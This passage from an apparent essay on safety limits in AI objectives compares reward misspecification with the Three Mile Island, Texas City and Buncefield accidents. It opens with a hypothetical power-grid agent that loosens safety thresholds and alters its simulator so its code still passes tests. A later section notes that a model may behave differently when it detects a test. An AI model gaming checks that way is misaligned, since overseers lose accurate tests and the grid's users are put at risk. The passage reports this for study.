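Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a designer can usually patch any particular failure caused by an omission once someone has identified it. In their example, an agent managing a power grid reduces the number of outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and it alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. A designer could forbid both actions, but could not forbid every other trick in advance. Patching works well when damage builds up slowly, is easy to see and can be undone, but it works poorly for a sudden change like those in the traffic tasks, or for a blackout that happens before anyone has looked at the thresholds.

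Leaving an attribute out of the objective doesn't always make it worse. In one of Pan and colleagues' Atari tasks, the agent was rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the intended reward was the game score. More capable agents flew better, survived longer and also scored more points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that every attribute eventually competes with every other, and in practice some never will. An omission is therefore less alarming on average, but in a particular case nobody can check whether a forgotten attribute competes with the task.

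A different objection is that designers may no longer need to list things like vases and lava, because present-day language models were trained on a great deal of text about them and about what people care about. Turner answers that an AI may know what people want without acting on it, because its behaviour depends on its objective. This answer is weaker when the objective comes from human judgements, because a reward model trained on those judgements can penalise harms that no designer listed. As the half-weight example shows, even a rough penalty helps a lot. But the reward model can still miss harms that the judges couldn't see or that never came up in the examples they judged.

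Finally, all these defaults can make an agent useless. An AUP agent with a high coefficient stands still, a robot with locked features waits for permission, and a cautious planner drives past the gold. For many tasks this failure is tolerable, because the user soon notices that nothing is getting done and can loosen the restriction. It is not tolerable when inaction is dangerous. For example, a reactor that generates its own heat needs something to keep the coolant flowing, so a controller that does nothing can cause an accident.

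## What plant accidents show about missing and misplaced limits

On 28 March 1979, emergency cooling started automatically in a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators cut it back to respect a limit on the water level in one vessel, which contributed to the partial meltdown of the core. In 2005, overfilling led to explosions at BP's refinery in Texas City and at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. Limits at these two sites were missing or had stopped working.

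### Three Mile Island: a limit on the wrong variable

The water in this kind of reactor is far above its normal boiling point and stays liquid only because it is under pressure. A vessel called the pressurizer, which holds part water and part steam, keeps the pressure steady. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) describes how operators learned to watch the pressurizer's water level carefully. If the level was high enough, they inferred that the reactor had enough water. This inference is normally sound because the rest of the circuit is full of liquid water.

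Just before 4 a.m., some of the crew were repairing a minor water purification system. The pumps that supplied the steam generators then stopped, pressure in the reactor circuit rose, and a relief valve on the pressurizer opened. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. The light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

As the pressure dropped, water began to boil elsewhere in the circuit, and the steam pushed water into the pressurizer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pressurizer has room for 10 units and is half full of water, while the rest of the circuit holds 100 units of water. The plant then loses 15 units through the valve, and steam takes up 20 units outside the pressurizer. The pressurizer now holds 10 units of water and the rest of the circuit holds 80. The level reading has risen from 50% to 100%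 even though the total amount of water has fallen from 105 units to 90.

Operators had also learned not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its cushion of steam a small disturbance could raise the pressure sharply. They therefore throttled the emergency pumps. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

The limit was there for a good reason and the operators kept to it, but it protected the reactor only while a high level meant plenty of water. A steep penalty on a high level would have led to the same mistake. US regulators later required plants to display how close the water is to boiling. That display would have exposed the false reading.

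### Texas City: no limit at the top of the tower

At Texas City on 23 March 2005, a crew restarting a distillation tower pumped in flammable liquid for over three hours without letting any out. The resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found that the plant's documents set no safe upper limit for the liquid level in the tower, and that there was no automatic trip to stop the feed if the level got too high.

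The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level transmitter measured only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet. When the liquid rose above that span, the transmitter could not show how full the tower was. On the day of the accident, its reading fell as the liquid rose.

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
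| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The transmitter, which was wrongly calibrated, measured the liquid level by sensing the buoyancy of a submerged weight. Once liquid covers the weight, the reading depends on the liquid's density, which falls as the liquid heats up. That would explain why the reading declined steadily. The operator at the control board expected the level to drop as the tower warmed, so the false reading looked right.

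One high-level alarm, which used the same transmitter, sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion ten hours later. A second alarm, with its own switch set at about 7.9 feet, never sounded, and the operator took this as confirmation that the level had dropped. Nobody could check the level by eye because the sight glass had been too dirty to read for several years.

The operators could have calculated the level. Feed entered at about 20,000 barrels a day, enough to raise the level by about 38 feet an hour. The night shift had left 13 feet of liquid in the tower, so the level would have been about 67 feet by 11:16, which matches the CSB's figure. A faulty meter showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving, but even someone who believed that meter and the transmitter would have calculated about 52 feet. The control system showed inflow and outflow on separate screens, and the startup procedure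 didn't include the calculation.

Filling the tower too high had become routine. The procedure called for a reading of 50%, but in 15 of the 19 startups ending with that day's, the level went above the transmitter's range. Over those startups, the tower spent more than 50 hours above its high-level alarm and about five hours below its low-level alarm. Operators had reason to keep the level high, because losing it could damage the furnace, and a trip would shut the furnace down if too little liquid reached it. Keeping well away from this known limit took them towards overfilling, which had no limit to prevent it, much as the theory of omitted attributes predicts.

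The tower did have a working limit on pressure, but relief valves are safe only if the place they empty into can safely take what they release. When liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower, three relief valves opened and kept the tower from bursting. In six minutes they released about 51,900 gallons into a drum and stack that could hold 22,800, and liquid shot out of the top of the stack, which was open to the air.

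The written startup procedure required a test of every alarm, but the day before the explosion a supervisor stopped the technicians because there was no time, and then initialled the step as complete. The test was meant to be a hard constraint, and the supervisor traded it off against the schedule. The initials left no record of the violation, whereas a slack variable in a controller would have recorded it.

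### Buncefield: two safeguards that had stopped working

The tank at Buncefield had an upper limit and an automatic trip, both of which the Texas City tower lacked. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority (the British regulators of major accident hazards), explains why neither stopped the tank from overflowing.

Petrol began flowing into Tank 912 on the evening of 10 December 2005. At 3:05 the next morning, the tank's gauge stuck. All three of the tank's alarms depended on that gauge, so none sounded. The supervisors relied on alarms to know when a tank was nearly full, and their screen could fully display only one tank at a time.

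A separate high-level switch should then have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. To test the switch, a technician raised a lever to simulate a full tank, then returned it to horizontal. If the lever dropped below horizontal, it disabled the switch. A padlock was meant to hold the lever level, but the installers apparently thought it was there to prevent tampering and left it off. After a test, the lever was either in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

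Petrol began to overflow at 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres escaped. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which also started a pump for the firefighting water. A spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour. Over 40 people were injured but nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday. The fire destroyed most of the site, according to *Buncefield response*, a summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

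The walls around the tanks should have contained the spilled fuel, but several leaked at the joints, and fuel and firefighting foam reached the groundwater. The Major Incident Investigation Board's *recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* therefore mainly emphasize keeping the fuel inside the tanks.

Staff also understood that slowing or stopping two of the three pipelines, which were part of a system other people controlled, could bring the site a financial penalty. They faced no comparable penalty for letting a tank fill past its alarms, which they sometimes did when storage was short.

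### How gracefully the limits failed

By the four measures of graceful failure, all three accidents score badly.

| | Three Mile Island | Texas City | Buncefield |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the limit | On the wrong variable | Absent for high level; a separate alarm failed | Present but not working |
| Size of the harm | Reactor wrecked, little radiation released outside | 15 dead, 180 injured | Over 40 injured, most of the site destroyed |
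| Duration | Valve open for over two hours | Over three hours of filling, six minutes of release | Overflow of about 24 minutes, fire of five days |
| Noticed in time? | No, operators misread the leak | No, staff learned of the overflow less than a minute before the explosion | No, drivers and passers-by saw the vapour cloud |
| Reversible? | No | No | No, and groundwater pollution remained |

Three Mile Island did the least harm of these accidents because its containment building did not depend on the operators reading the water level correctly. People at Buncefield noticed the danger too late to prevent the explosion, and their response probably ignited the vapour.

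Penalties based on the same instruments would not have prevented these accidents. At Texas City, a penalty on the measured level would have shrunk as the tower filled, and at Buncefield it would have stayed constant while the tank overflowed. A working trip with its own sensor would probably have prevented either explosion. The accidents therefore support independent measurement more than they support choosing limits over penalties.

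These accidents do expose a weakness of trips. A failed switch looks the same as a working one that hasn't been triggered. When a controller uses a reading continuously, people at least have a chance to notice that the reading is wrong. At Buncefield, though, staff had seen the gauge stick repeatedly and kept using it.

### Looking for hazards in advance

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a systematic search for limits missing from a design. A team goes through the plant's drawings one section at a time and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each quantity to identify possible deviations. For each deviation, the team lists possible causes, consequences and safeguards, and someone takes responsibility for any gap.

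A study of the Texas City tower might have produced these rows.

| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard in March 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow out | Closed outlet valve | Tower fills | Operator compares two screens |
| More level | More flow in than out | Liquid enters the overhead pipe | Two alarms, no trip |
| Less flow to the furnace | Level too low | Furnace tubes overheat | Alarm and automatic trip |
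| More pressure | Liquid in the overhead pipe | Tower may burst | Relief valves that empty into an open stack |

The method is useful because nobody has to imagine the whole accident first. "More level" comes up because the tower has a level, and the second row then shows the missing trip. The hazard was also well known in the industry. The CSB cites a review of 900 distillation tower malfunctions, which found that half of the malfunctions at the tower's base involved too much liquid.

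A HAZOP can still miss quantities that aren't on the drawings, and it depends on the team recognising how serious a consequence could be. The operators at Buncefield knew that several tanks could burn at once, but they had only assessed a fire in one. The British regulators concluded that, given what was known at the time, nobody could reasonably have expected such a violent explosion. A better study might have led to better containment walls, even if it hadn't predicted the explosion.

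The two investigations give examples of what such studies can catch and miss, but neither measured how often the studies find a missing limit.

### Reviewing changes

Management of change is the rule that someone must review a modification, including a change to staffing or procedures, before it takes effect. The reviewer asks which earlier safety assumptions the change would break and what else must change with it.

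Texas City shows that a correct safety review can have no effect. When BP gave the control board operator another unit to run in 2001, reviewers called for two board operators at every planned startup. On the day of the explosion, only one board operator was running the three units, and he had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. Supervisors could also mark startup steps as "not applicable" without any review. The tower's maximum pressure was lowered to 40 pounds per square inch in 2003, but its safe-limits document still listed 70.

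Buncefield's own safety report required a review before anyone replaced critical equipment, but nobody carried one out when the new high-level switch went in on 1 July 2004. A review that asked how to test the switch might have uncovered the purpose of the padlock. Auditors had checked that the site had management systems, but not whether anyone used them.

### Testing a safeguard that seldom acts

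Because a failed trip gives no sign of its failure, plants run proof tests, in which someone simulates the dangerous condition and checks that the trip responds. If a device fails at a rate of λ per year and technicians test it every T years, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 years on average. The chance that the device is out of action when the plant needs it is then about

λT/2.

A switch that fails once in 50 years and is tested every year is not working about 1% of the time. Testing it every three months reduces this to 0.25%.

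This assumes that the test leaves the switch working. If a fraction h of tests leave it disabled until the next one, the chance that it is out of action rises to roughly λT/2 + h. With h at 5%, the same switch is out of action about 6% of the time with yearly tests and still about 5% with quarterly ones. More frequent testing barely helps, because the tests cause most of the failures. At Buncefield, testing left the switch disabled, and the manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal.

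Ordinary operation can also test an alarm without extra work. During the night before the Texas City explosion, the liquid rose past the set points of both high-level alarms, but only one sounded. This was a clear sign that the second alarm's switch had failed, and there were still ten hours to act on it. Nobody noticed, partly because the operators didn't know at what level that alarm should sound.

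### Near misses and misleading indicators

A near-miss report records an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Such reports matter because major accidents are too rare for a count of them to be a good measure of risk. Before the day of the accident, BP had started up the tower 18 times in five years without an explosion. If startups were independent and equally risky, that history would still be compatible with a 15% chance of an explosion each time. The records of those startups also showed repeated high levels and pressures, which were a much better warning.

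The CSB counted eight serious incidents involving the unit's blowdown drum between 1994 and 2004. Six released vapour at or near ground level and two led to fires, but the refinery's owners investigated only three. In one of the eight, another tower in the same unit overfilled while operators relied on a faulty level transmitter. BP had a program to record when equipment went outside its limits, but nobody had switched on its reports to managers, and it contained no upper limit for the tower's level.

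Buncefield's gauge stuck 14 times in just over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle. They did not record these failures in the electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

Managers at Texas City paid more attention to injuries such as falls than to explosions and large releases, which were the greater danger. A low injury rate gave them false confidence, although 23 people had died at the refinery in the previous 30 years. The rate measured everyday accidents to individual workers. The whole company repeated the error made at Three Mile Island by relying on a reassuring number to judge a danger that the number did not measure.

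### Counterparts in training learned systems

All four procedures have some counterpart in work on learned systems, though the match is closer for some than for others.

The nearest equivalent of a hazard study is red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, as Dai and colleagues did between rounds of training their chatbot. Red-teaming usually starts from failures that someone has thought of, but designers could instead start from a list of quantities, as a HAZOP does. A team that applied the guide word "more" to everything emitted or affected by the delivery robot whose reward omits noise would consider "more noise" even if nobody had complained about it.

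Management of change would mean repeating the safety tests whenever developers alter the reward, the training data, the tools or the setting where the model is used. The Claude 4 models needed this kind of review when they moved from chat to tasks with software tools, because their safety training had mostly covered chat. An engineer could also use it to catch a penalty coefficient that a new production target had made too small.

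Engineers can proof-test a safety filter outside the policy in the same way, by sending it a forbidden command at intervals and checking that the equipment receives a safe one. The test has to include the sensor and the actuator, or it would miss a fault like the stuck gauge. A limit trained into a language model is harder to test, because the model may behave differently if it detects the test.

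Near-miss reporting should be easiest of all, since software can log every filter correction, every use of slack and every episode over its limit. But Texas City also had years of electronic records, and they didn't prevent the explosion there. Someone has to decide in advance how many corrections will trigger an investigation, and must have the authority to stop the system.

### The limits that quietly worked

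Accident reports cannot show how often fixed limits fail, because they leave out the cases where the limits worked. Suppose 1,000 tanks with automatic trips come close to overflowing, and the trips fail in 1% of cases. Ten tanks overflow, leading to ten accident reports. The other 990 trips close their valves, which may be logged but doesn't lead to an accident report. If another 20 tanks have no trip and all overflow, a third of the 30 accident reports will involve a failed trip, even though the trips worked 99% of the time.

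The reports also overrepresent severe failures. The CSB conducted 370 interviews and reviewed over 30,000 documents because 15 people had died. If a trip fails but a passing worker sees the rising liquid and shuts a valve, there is probably no public report.

Hindsight is another difficulty, because investigators who know how an accident ended can usually find broken rules that seem to explain it. The CSB partly avoided this by examining the earlier startups. It found many of the same departures from procedure in startups that ended safely, so breaking the procedure cannot by itself explain the explosion. The earlier startups also provide a total to compare accidents against, which is rarely available, but they cover only one tower.

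Engineers can estimate how reliable a limit is only if they count every time it should have acted, including the times it did. For a learned controller, that means recording the filter's successful corrections as carefully as its failures.
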